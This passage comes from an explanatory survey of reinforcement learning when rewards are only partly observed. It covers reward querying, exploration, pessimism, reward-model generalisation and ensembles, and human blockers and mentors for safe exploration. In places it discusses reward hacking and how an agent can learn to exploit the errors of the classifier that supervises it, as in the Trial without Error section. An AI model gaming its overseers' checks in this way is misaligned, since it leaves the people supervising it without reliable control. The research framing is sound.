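| Guess at random each evening, with a 25% chance of mopping, and never ask (Thompson sampling) | 12.5 |
| Mop once, ask, then use the better method | 29.75 |

In the last plan, the first evening brings −0.5 − 3 = −3.5 points. Each of the other 19 evenings brings 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points on average, so the information adds 0.75 points per evening compared with sweeping. To get it, the robot gives up 3 points for the query and 1.5 points for mopping instead of sweeping on the first evening. With n evenings in total, asking is better than always sweeping if 0.75(n − 1) is greater than 4.5, so the robot should ask if it has at least eight evenings and otherwise just sweep. Mopping once without asking is always worse than sweeping, because the robot gives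 up 1.5 points and learns nothing.

This calculation is easy only because a single inspection is enough to determine the answer. Schulze and Evans describe a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. One more evaluation will almost certainly not change which treatment looks better, so an agent that considers only the next evaluation will value it at close to zero and stop, even if another hundred evaluations together would be worth their cost.

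An exact answer requires planning over every record of results the agent might accumulate. For K actions with yes-or-no rewards and n trials, Krueger and colleagues estimate that there are on the order of n^(2K) such records, which is 10⁴⁸ for six actions and 10,000 trials. Their shortcut estimates m, the number of queries it would take for the second-best action to overtake the best. The agent queries only if c × m, where c is the price of a query, is less than a constant times the loss it expects from committing permanently to the action that currently looks best. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50, this rule always did slightly worse than the best competitor, but its performance held up better when the price changed.

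When actions lead to new states, the agent must also decide which rewards matter. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for that position can't affect the choice of policy, and querying it is a waste. Schulze and Evans tested this with Late Fork, an environment where the path splits only at the last step, so only the rewards after the split are worth querying. In Early Fork, the path splits at once, and all the rewards matter. The agent can learn the layout by moving around without querying rewards, so it may do best to map the paths before making any queries.

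Schulze and Evans's own algorithm, BAMCP++, decides whether to query by simulating possible futures. An earlier version queried far too rarely because its simulated agent mostly failed to use the answers, which made them look worthless. In BAMCP++, the simulated agent learns from the answers. In a test with two actions, one gave 1 point 20% of the time, the other gave 1 point 80% of the time, and each query deducted 0.5 points. With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ came close to the best policy's return minus the 1.5 points deducted for three queries. The earlier version did little better than choosing at random.

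On 25 random tasks with five states, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2 points, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each action the first N times the agent tries it. The simple rule scored higher on longer tasks. In a ten-state Early Fork with 50 episodes, it scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because the same number of simulations had to cover a much longer plan.

### Choosing which rewards to label

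A designer who has recorded behaviour but can label only a limited number of states must also choose which rewards to observe, but does not have to get the agent to the right place. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) starts with a dataset that contains no rewards and obtains them for a fixed number of states. It then runs Q-learning on the whole dataset, setting each missing reward to zero or to the lowest possible value.

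The best way to choose which states to label depends on the task. The table gives the average return with 30% of states labelled. CliffWalk is a walk beside a cliff, and TwoRooms is a pair of rooms joined by a narrow passage.

| How the designer picks states | CliffWalk | TwoRooms |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to visits in the dataset | −462.5 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to visits by the latest trained policy | −93.0 | 0.1 |
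| Mostly near the state that currently looks best | −370.0 | 0.1 |
| Uniformly at random | −1,274.6 | 0.5 |
| Best possible choice | about −84 | 1.0 |

In CliffWalk, it helps to retrain after each label and then label the states the new policy visits, probably because this exposes the policy's dangerous mistakes. In TwoRooms, the states connecting the rooms are crucial but rare in the data, so uniform sampling is more likely to include them.

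Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the best sets of states include those along the best path and, if movement is partly random, nearby states that help the agent recover from a slip. The sets also include traps, even when the budget is small. If a missing reward counts as zero, an unlabelled trap looks harmless, as the penalty cells did in the 3-by-3 grids.

Finding the best 25 of 50 states by exhaustive search would require evaluating about 10¹⁴ sets. Adding one state at a time, always the one that most improves the trained policy, came close to the best result with far fewer evaluations. But each evaluation measures a policy's true return, which is also a form of feedback, so a designer who can't provide reward labels may not be able to run these evaluations either.

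### Directed exploration

In a Mon-MDP, seeing a reward may take a whole sequence of actions, such as finding the owner and then asking. Parisi and colleagues' 2024 exploration algorithm doesn't try to estimate what a look is worth. It makes the agent visit every combination of joint state and joint action, whether or not the combination looks promising. At each step t, the agent does the following:

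1. It picks the state–action pair with the lowest visit count N as its goal, using a fixed order to break ties.
2. It calculates β = log t / N for that goal.
3. If β is above a threshold, it takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it exploits, taking the action with the highest estimated value Q.

Because these are joint states, collecting the small coin with monitoring on is a separate goal from collecting it with monitoring off. The agent therefore has to push the button eventually, no matter how bad that action looks.

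To learn how to reach each possible goal, the agent keeps a separate table S for that goal. It learns these tables with the Q-learning rule, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The monitor can't hide this reward because the agent can always detect whether it has reached its goal. The agent usually takes the action with the highest S value for its current goal, but it sometimes acts at random because the tables are inaccurate at first.

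The threshold in the experiments was 0.01. After 10,000 steps, log t is about 9.2, so the agent exploits only if it has visited every pair at least 922 times. After a million steps, it needs only 1,382 visits to each pair. The agent therefore never stops exploring, but it spends a smaller share of its time exploring as t grows.

The convergence proof makes this precise. Let D be an upper limit on the average number of steps the agent needs to reach any goal from any state. By step t, the agent has set out for any particular goal fewer than (log t / threshold) + 1 times. With |S| joint states and |A| joint actions, the expected share of time it has spent exploring is therefore less than

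|S| |A| D (log t / threshold + 1) / t

which shrinks to zero as t grows. The required number of visits still grows without limit, so the agent tries every pair infinitely often. With a reward model and the earlier conditions on the monitor, it converges to the best policy. A finite D exists only if the agent can get from any state to any other, which the earlier theorem also required.

Parisi and colleagues tested the algorithm in eight small environments, each with fully visible rewards and then with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time, one was operated by a button, one offered four experts but only one at a time, and another turned on only after the agent took the right sequence of penalized actions. They compared the algorithm with pure optimism, epsilon-greedy choice and three methods that add exploration bonuses, all using the same kind of reward model.

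Over 100 runs per task, directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the great majority of runs across all environments and monitors. Pure optimism did best when rewards were visible and movement was predictable, but hiding rewards at random half the time made it settle on worse policies. In River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back, directed exploration did not clearly beat the competitors. However, in one run of 40,000 steps in River Swim with the button monitor, directed exploration visited every pair at least 374 times, while some competitors never tried certain actions with monitoring on.

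These scores come from pausing training and testing the agent's best current policy without exploration. During training, β never fell to the threshold, so the agent was still exploring at the end. Some environments contain cells that earn −10, and the algorithm keeps sending the agent back to them, both with monitoring on and with it off. The results therefore show that the agent learns a good policy, but they don't show that it learns safely.

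### Optimism about some rewards and pessimism about others

Directed exploration explores useless parts of the environment as thoroughly as the route to the goal. It also cannot use advance knowledge of the monitor, and if a reward is never visible, its behaviour depends on the initial value the programmer chose for the reward model. Kazemipour and colleagues address all three problems with Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm named after model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, an older method for ordinary MDPs.

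The agent keeps running estimates of the environment rewards R̄ᵉ, the monitor rewards R̄ᵐ and the transition probabilities. At the start of each episode it uses these estimates to plan a policy, which it follows until the episode ends. There are two kinds of episode, which differ in the reward the agent plans for.

In an optimise episode, the agent tries to do the task well. It plans with the reward

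R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N

Nᵉ counts how many times the agent has seen the environment reward for this environment state and action, Nᵐ counts how many times it has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and N counts visits to the joint state-action pair. The constants βᵉ, βᵐ and β set the size of the bonuses. Adding a separate bonus for each thing the agent is unsure of is ordinary optimism. But if the agent has never seen the environment reward (Nᵉ = 0), it replaces the first two terms with the lowest reward the environment can give.

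With this pessimism alone, the agent might stop trying to see rewards that it could have seen with more attempts. In an observe episode, it therefore receives an artificial reward for trying to see environment rewards it has never seen. The artificial reward is an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. After n failed attempts, it equals 1 − e^(−b/n), where b is a confidence constant. With b = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The incentive to keep trying therefore shrinks if the environment reward never appears, and ends once the agent has seen it. A further bonus, which shrinks as 1/√N, accounts for uncertainty about transitions.

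The theoretical version puts all the observe episodes at the start. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes was limited to the base-1.005 logarithm of the total number of episodes. By that formula, nearly all of the first 1,460 or so episodes are for observing, but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000.

If the designer tells the agent how the monitor works, the agent only has to learn about the environment. It uses the true probability of seeing each reward instead of the upper estimate, and it drops the bonus for monitor rewards.

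The planning reward in an observe episode leaves out the penalty for monitoring and the estimated environment rewards, so the agent may knowingly cross a harmful cell to observe a reward it hasn't seen. The pessimism applies to the policy the agent eventually adopts and gives little protection during the search.

### How long learning can take

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on learning time in Mon-MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case return at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

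|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

- |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions.
- H is the maximum length of an episode.
- ε is the shortfall in return that the designer will accept.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and affects the bound only through a logarithm.
- γ is the discount factor.
- ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward.

Because the bound uses the worst-case return, it also covers unsolvable tasks. In solvable tasks, the best worst-case return equals the return of the ordinary best policy. The proof gives the bound in this form when 1/ρ is larger than |S|. Otherwise, learning the transitions takes longest, and |S| replaces 1/ρ.

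The bound is far too loose for planning a training run. Halving ε multiplies it by 8, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The bound is most useful for showing what makes learning slow. In particular, its 1/ρ factor matches the lower limit for any reliable learner.

In practice, the algorithm did better than directed exploration on 43 of the 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the 2024 experiments, and about equally well on the other five.

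Kazemipour and colleagues also built a grid called Bottleneck, in which some cells earn −10 but never show it. Their agent learned to avoid those cells and reach the goal, even when the monitor, while on, showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. Telling the agent how this monitor worked reduced the steps it needed by 30% on average. An agent using directed exploration kept walking through the cells with hidden rewards, because its reward model started with random values near zero and nothing corrected them. When the model started at −10 instead, this agent could eventually learn to avoid the cells, but it struggled with the larger monitors.

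Removing parts of the new algorithm showed why it needs both kinds of episode. Without pessimism, the agent kept returning to the hidden cells, looking for a reward. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it did well when the monitor always showed the visible rewards, but failed when the monitor showed them only 5% of the time, because it stopped seeking rewards it could have seen.

### What pessimism costs

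Bottleneck favours a pessimistic agent because its hidden cells earn the lowest possible reward. Pessimism can reduce an agent's reward when the hidden outcomes are better than that. Suppose an agent chooses between gold and a path whose result is always hidden, with Bottleneck's rewards of 0.1 for gold, 1 for the treasure chest and −10 for the snake. A pessimist takes the gold, which earns 0.9 less per episode than the path if the path leads to the chest, and 10.1 more if it leads to the snake. The hidden path is better on average only if the chance of a chest is above about 92%, so pessimism is a good policy here for an agent without strong evidence that the path leads to the chest.

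The balance changes if most hidden rewards are harmless. Suppose a household camera has a blind spot in the only corridor to the kitchen, and crossing it actually earns 0. The pessimistic robot assumes it earns −10, so it won't cross to do an evening chore worth 1 point. More experience can't correct this mistake, because the robot never sees rewards earned in the blind spot. Its total loss therefore grows by 1 point every evening.

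The size of the problem also depends on the lowest possible reward, which the designer must supply. If the designer enters −1,000 to be safe, the robot won't cross the blind spot even for a chore worth 900 points. If the designer enters −1 and the true reward is −10, the robot may cross when it shouldn't, and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. To do better, the robot needs another source of information, such as similar places where it has seen the reward, or a mentor who knows what the crossing is worth.

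## Carrying lessons from watched to unwatched situations

A household robot may never have seen a score for crossing its camera's blind spot, but it may have seen hundreds for crossing other corridors. Unlike a lookup table, a neural network can use those scores to estimate the missing one, because it uses the same numbers (its weights) to estimate every situation. Adjusting the weights to fit one corridor also shifts the estimates for similar corridors.

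### From a table to a network

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Montaser Mohammedalamen and Michael Bowling replace the tabular reward model with a neural network R(sᵉ, aᵉ; θ) with weights θ. Whenever the monitor shows a reward, the learner stores it with the state and action that produced it. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between the network's predictions and these stored rewards.

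A second network estimates action values. This deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural version of Q-learning, uses the reward model's predictions at every step, as the tabular learner did.

The value network receives both the environment state and the monitor state, so its value estimates can include the penalty for being watched. The reward model still receives only the environment state and action.

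This design can find the best policy even in some tasks that a table can't solve. The network has no more evidence than the table, but it learns one of the reward functions that fit the observations, usually one in which similar inputs earn similar rewards. The agent does well if the real rewards follow the same pattern, but if they don't, it will never see a reward that corrects the mistake.

### A robot that can ask to be watched

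Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the idea on a simulated robot that waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot can move in four directions, water or stay put. In the basic version, eight fully dry plants start in random cells, and each needs two waterings. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns 1 point, watering a wet plant earns −1, and watering the bare floor earns −0.2. On each step, a randomly chosen plant has a 5% chance of drying out by one level. An episode lasts 100 steps.

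The robot sees an 11-by-11 window centred on itself. Six numbers for each cell encode the robot's position, the plant's type and dryness, and the walls. Mohammedalamen and Bowling calculate that a table would have to cover more than 10²¹ states.

In the first experiment, the robot could ask to be watched on any step for a penalty of 0.2. The best policy never asks, but the robot has to ask for a while to learn it. With the reward model, the robot came close to the best possible return and soon stopped asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared this with neural versions of two simpler treatments of ⊥. They report that the learner that counted ⊥ as 0 kept asking all the time, while the one that skipped the update asked only when it watered a plant.

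These two descriptions may have been swapped, since they reverse the pattern from the 3-by-3 grids. A learner that counts ⊥ as 0 values crossing bare floor at 0 when unwatched and −0.2 when watched, so it has no reason to ask there. The training scores also suggest a swap. Measured by the area under the training curve, the reward model scored 20.0, counting ⊥ as 0 scored 14.3, and skipping the update scored −1.0. Asking on every step would lose about 12.7 discounted points per episode, so the learner with the lowest score, which skips the update, is probably the one that always asks. Either way, both simpler learners did worse than the reward model.

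### A room watched on one side

In the second experiment, the robot couldn't ask for anything. The monitor showed every reward in the left half of the room and none in the right half. Both halves had the same number of plants. A reward table would have no data for the right half, so under the worst-case rule of Kazemipour and colleagues, the robot would assume every action there earns −1 and stay on the left.

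The neural reward model trained only on the left half, but the robot using it watered plants properly in both halves and earned nearly the same reward in each. A dry plant looks much the same on either side of the room because the window is centred on the robot. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small remaining difference to the walls, which look different on the two sides. The learner that counted ⊥ as 0 watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. The learner that skipped updates watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near walls.

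To measure how well the reward model carries over, Mohammedalamen and Bowling define an overgeneralisation ratio:

(average of (R − rᵉ)² where the reward is hidden) / (average of (R − rᵉ)² where the reward is visible)

A ratio near 1 means the predictions are about as accurate in unwatched situations as in watched ones, while a ratio far above 1 means the model has applied its lessons where they don't hold. In the half-watched room, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 over ten runs. Only the experimenters can calculate the ratio, because its numerator requires the rewards that the agent never sees.

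### Plants and cacti

The third experiment added four cacti to the unwatched half. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never sees this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

The observations did distinguish cacti from ordinary plants. Three of the six numbers for each cell encode the plant type, which is [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus. But in the watched half, the first and second numbers were always both 1 or both 0, so the data couldn't show which mattered for the reward. A network that had learned to rely on the second number would treat a cactus as an ordinary plant. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the general problem that training data place few limits on what a network predicts for unfamiliar inputs, and some of those predictions can be falsely high.

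The overgeneralisation ratio in this experiment was about 2.05 billion. This figure is a poor measure of harm because the ratio divides by the error on watched cases, which was almost zero. For example, if the average squared error is 0.3 on unwatched steps and 0.003 on watched steps, the ratio is 100. If more training reduces the watched error to 0.00000003 and leaves the unwatched error unchanged, the ratio rises to 10 million, although the robot waters just as many cacti as before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling saw the ratio grow in this way as training continued.

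They report an uncertainty of ± 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times the ratio itself, so the exact value means little. The ratio can also look too good. A model with an error of 0.3 in both halves would have a ratio of 1, even though its predictions on the unwatched side would be just as bad. The error on cacti and the number of times the robot waters them are better measures of the problem.

### Planning for the worst predictions

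To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted a method that *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) developed for ordinary MDPs. Many different reward models fit the same data, so separately trained networks can disagree about a situation. The agent should be careful when they do, but if they agree, the data are probably sufficient to determine the reward.

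The version for Mon-MDPs works as follows:

1. Train 500 reward models on the watched steps, each with different random starting weights.
2. Draw N of them at random. In the experiments, N was 10.
3. For each state and action, average the k lowest of the N predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and average the results.
5. Train the value network on this cautious estimate instead of on one model's prediction.

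The designer sets the level of caution through k. With k = N (10-of-10), the method simply averages all the models, while 1-of-10 uses only the lowest prediction in each group. Suppose that one group of ten models makes these predictions for watering:

| Plant | Predictions | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dry plant | All between 0.98 and 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
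| Unfamiliar plant | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.6, −0.9 | 0.28 | −0.26 | −0.90 |

All three settings favour watering the ordinary plant. For the unfamiliar plant, the 10-of-10 setting favours watering over staying put, which earns 0, but the 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 settings don't.

The original method finds the k models under which the agent's whole policy does worst, changes the policy slightly to do better under them, and repeats. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that this process approaches the best policy for the chosen level of caution, provided the agent knows how its actions change the state. The Mon-MDP version instead picks the lowest predictions separately for each state and action, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

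An experiment with images suggests that this difference matters. The agent saw a handwritten digit and could either name it or ask for help. A correct name earned 1 point, a wrong name earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing instead. An agent with one network asked for help less than 2% of the time. A 1-of-20 agent asked 29% of the time when it chose the worst models for all the pictures together, and 89% when it chose them for each picture separately. It still named at least 96% of new digits correctly.

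The agent also needed enough ordinary experience to become cautious. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digit images, with some noise in the rewards, lowering k didn't make the agent more cautious. The networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably earned 0.25, so they couldn't identify it as the safe choice. With 10% of the images, the agent was even more cautious than with all of them.

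### The botanical garden

The last watering experiment tested the cautious method on unfamiliar plants. The watched half contained four ordinary plants and four cacti, so this time the robot could see the penalty for watering a cactus. The unwatched half had the same mix plus four novel plants, whose codes came from the five that the other plants and the floor didn't use. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

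| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, watched half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unwatched half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

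With one reward model, the robot watered the novel plant [1, 0, 0] more often than the ordinary plants in the watched half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated this plant as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The result varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02 waterings.

Both cautious settings cut the watering of this plant to about a fifth, but most of the reduction came from using many models, not from concentrating on the worst predictions. Plain averaging (10-of-10) lowered the number from 4.01 to 1.23, about 85% of the total drop to 0.75. Going from 5-of-10 to 1-of-10 made little difference.

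The large improvement came from one type of plant, because the other novel plants were rarely or never watered even without caution. No policy ever watered [0, 0, 1] or [1, 0, 1], and the single reward model watered [0, 1, 0] only about once in a hundred episodes. Waterings of [1, 1, 1] fell by more than half, but from only one in ten episodes.

The cautious robots watered ordinary plants more often than the robot with one reward model, probably because an ensemble's predictions are more accurate. But 1-of-10 watered them about 12% less than plain averaging did, which roughly indicates what was lost by being more cautious. Whether this was worthwhile depends on the actual effect of watering the novel plants. The results include watering counts but no true scores for these plants, so they show that the robot became more careful but not whether it made better decisions.

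### Limits of the experiments

All four experiments assume that the monitor reports rewards accurately. If the visible rewards are wrong, the network learns the error and can spread it to the unwatched half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and deliberately false rewards to later work.

The results also come from one small simulated task and one learning algorithm, DQN, with six basic actions. They don't show how the method would work with continuous actions, such as steering a vehicle, or how it compares with other ways of handling risk. Training the 500 models took about 83 hours of GPU time, and training time would be a serious obstacle with much larger networks.

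Performance also declined late in training. In the first experiment, the robot's reward fell after about 6 million steps, and it began asking to be watched again. In the half-watched room, rewards fell in both halves after 5 to 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect a loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually becomes less able to learn, but they haven't tested this explanation.

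### Errors that all the models share

The cautious method affects the robot's behavior only when the models disagree. If every model predicts 1 point for watering a cactus, the lowest prediction is also 1, so the robot waters the cactus at any setting of k.

This could well have happened in the third experiment, where the robot had never seen the penalty for watering a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling didn't test the cautious method there. But across ten separately trained runs, the ordinary robot watered cacti about as often as plants on average, which suggests that most of the networks made the same mistake and that an ensemble of them might have agreed on it.

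Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the problem for groups of language models that grade text. Their argument also applies to reward models. Each model's error can consist of a part c that all models share and a part u that differs between them. For J models with independent errors,

variance of the average prediction's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

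The shared error doesn't appear in the second line. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, the disagreement among ten models is only 0.09, while the error of their average has a variance of 1.01. With 500 models, that variance is still slightly above 1.

Analyzing the predictions alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model predicts 1 for watering a cactus, the true reward may be 1, or it may be −1, with every prediction 2 points too high. The predictions are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error takes either outside evidence or further assumptions. The same difficulty makes some Mon-MDPs unsolvable.

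Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't help either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the results of training on its average reward approach those of training on the average across all such models, so any bias in that average remains.

Models can share errors even in simple problems. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten networks to fit a curve with one input. Where the curve was hard to learn, the networks agreed closely but were clearly wrong. All ten had trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflected only the randomness of training, not how predictions would change with different data. The 500 watering models have a similar weakness because they all learned from the same half of the room.

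More varied models can reduce the problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of five reward models for language models. Ensembles whose members had gone through separate initial training worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage, and both worked better than single reward models. Some errors remained in every ensemble. For example, language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

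Caution can also be based on an explicit assumption about the rewards. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either act or abstain, where abstaining always earns 0 and acting can do unlimited harm. They assume a fixed limit on how quickly the reward can change between inputs, so similar inputs have similar rewards. The agent acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires an action known to be safe, and it fails if rewards can change faster than the designer assumed, as they might between a harmless plant and a cactus.

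The most direct remedy is to let the robot see the reward for a cactus. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it fits the training cases as well as the right one does. It proposes training on cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour, which requires a reliable reward in those cases. Moving one cactus to the watched half would provide such a case, but the designer has to be able to do this before the robot starts work.

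## Exploring under human intervention or a mentor's guidance

Moving a cactus to the watched half of the room helps only if someone already suspects that cacti matter. Without such help, an agent has to discover dangers for itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will almost certainly ruin itself if its designer also guarantees that it will eventually act optimally.

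### Why guaranteed optimality leads to ruin

The agent acts over a single lifetime without resets and earns rewards between 0 and 1. The guarantee, asymptotic optimality, requires that the value of its policy approach the best value achievable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap satisfies this, because no policy does better from inside the trap. The requirement is hard to meet because it must hold in every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those whose rules change after a million steps.

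A second assumption, "No Heaven", says that in the real environment no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

Together, these assumptions force the agent to carry out every computable sequence of actions infinitely often from any kind of situation that it can recognise and that keeps recurring. Suppose the household robot pulls a live cable out of the wall five times and then never again. A second world could be identical except that a sixth pull brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate that world, so the guarantee covers it. The robot has seen the same things in both worlds, so it doesn't make the sixth pull in the second world either, and it keeps earning less than it could, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the robot can never stop for good.

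If each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It can escape destruction only if the opportunities for destruction disappear. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunities incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no way left to destroy itself. A weaker guarantee, which Thompson sampling satisfies, requires the agent to be optimal only on average over time, but it has nearly the same consequence.

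An agent without the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent that can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a doubtful one that will give a reward of 1 from some unknown date, or never. Testing the doubtful action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, no later test is worth the reward the agent would give up. The agent may then miss the better action forever, which seems reasonable if some tests are fatal.

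*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. A useful guarantee therefore requires assuming that the agent can recover from any error, that it starts with knowledge of the dangers, or that it can get help. The ergodicity assumption is of the first kind.

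### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

An early experiment with outside help put a person between the agent and its environment. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, called the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person watching every step decides whether it would be catastrophic.
2. If so, the person substitutes a safe action and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward.
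3. The software records each proposal and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions from these records.
5. The Blocker takes over and stays in place permanently.

The experimenters set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, so it also blocked some harmless actions. They tested the scheme on three Atari games, in which they chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. A person supervised each new agent for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then supervised it for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

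| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The scheme cut the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 50, but it did not achieve the goal of learning without a single catastrophe. An earlier Blocker allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the rate fell to 0.0001 after retraining. In general, an agent that keeps searching for reward can learn to exploit the errors of the classifier that supervises it.

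In a comparison, agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them never stopped entirely. In Pong, this was because continued training kept overwriting what the agent had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action in a dangerous position varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the experimenters stopped the training and made the agent always take its preferred action, it no longer attempted any catastrophes.

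Human labour is a more serious obstacle. The supervision time is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophic proposal and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, it proposed one only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days, so the Blocker takes longer to train when the agent is safer. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

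Robotics researchers have since built many systems in which people can take over from a robot as it learns. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that these systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the corrections. It trains a second agent to do all three and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

A person who blocks an agent's actions has to recognise danger in the agent's plan, while a mentor who chooses the exploratory actions only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues point out that recognising danger can be harder than acting safely. People may never carry out some complicated and ruinous series of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, and still fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it.

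Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, hands over control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, that probability falls to zero, and Mentee's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed over control on about 6.7% of steps.

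But Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts to earn reward, a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar situation can still lead it into disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by making the agent pessimistic. The agent keeps many possible models of the world, each with a probability, and takes the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It hands over control if the modeled mentor's return in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

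The safety argument again uses a twin world. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot opening the gas valve, a twin model agrees with the true one until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the valve opens can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same until then. If β is high enough to include the twin, every plan that opens the valve has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks its mentor. If the twin starts with a probability of 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the chance that the agent is ever the first to open the valve is at most 1%. The designer doesn't have to know about the event in advance, but a program must be able to check whether it has happened within the time and memory limits that define the agent's models.

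A pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between actions worth 1 and 0.5 by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

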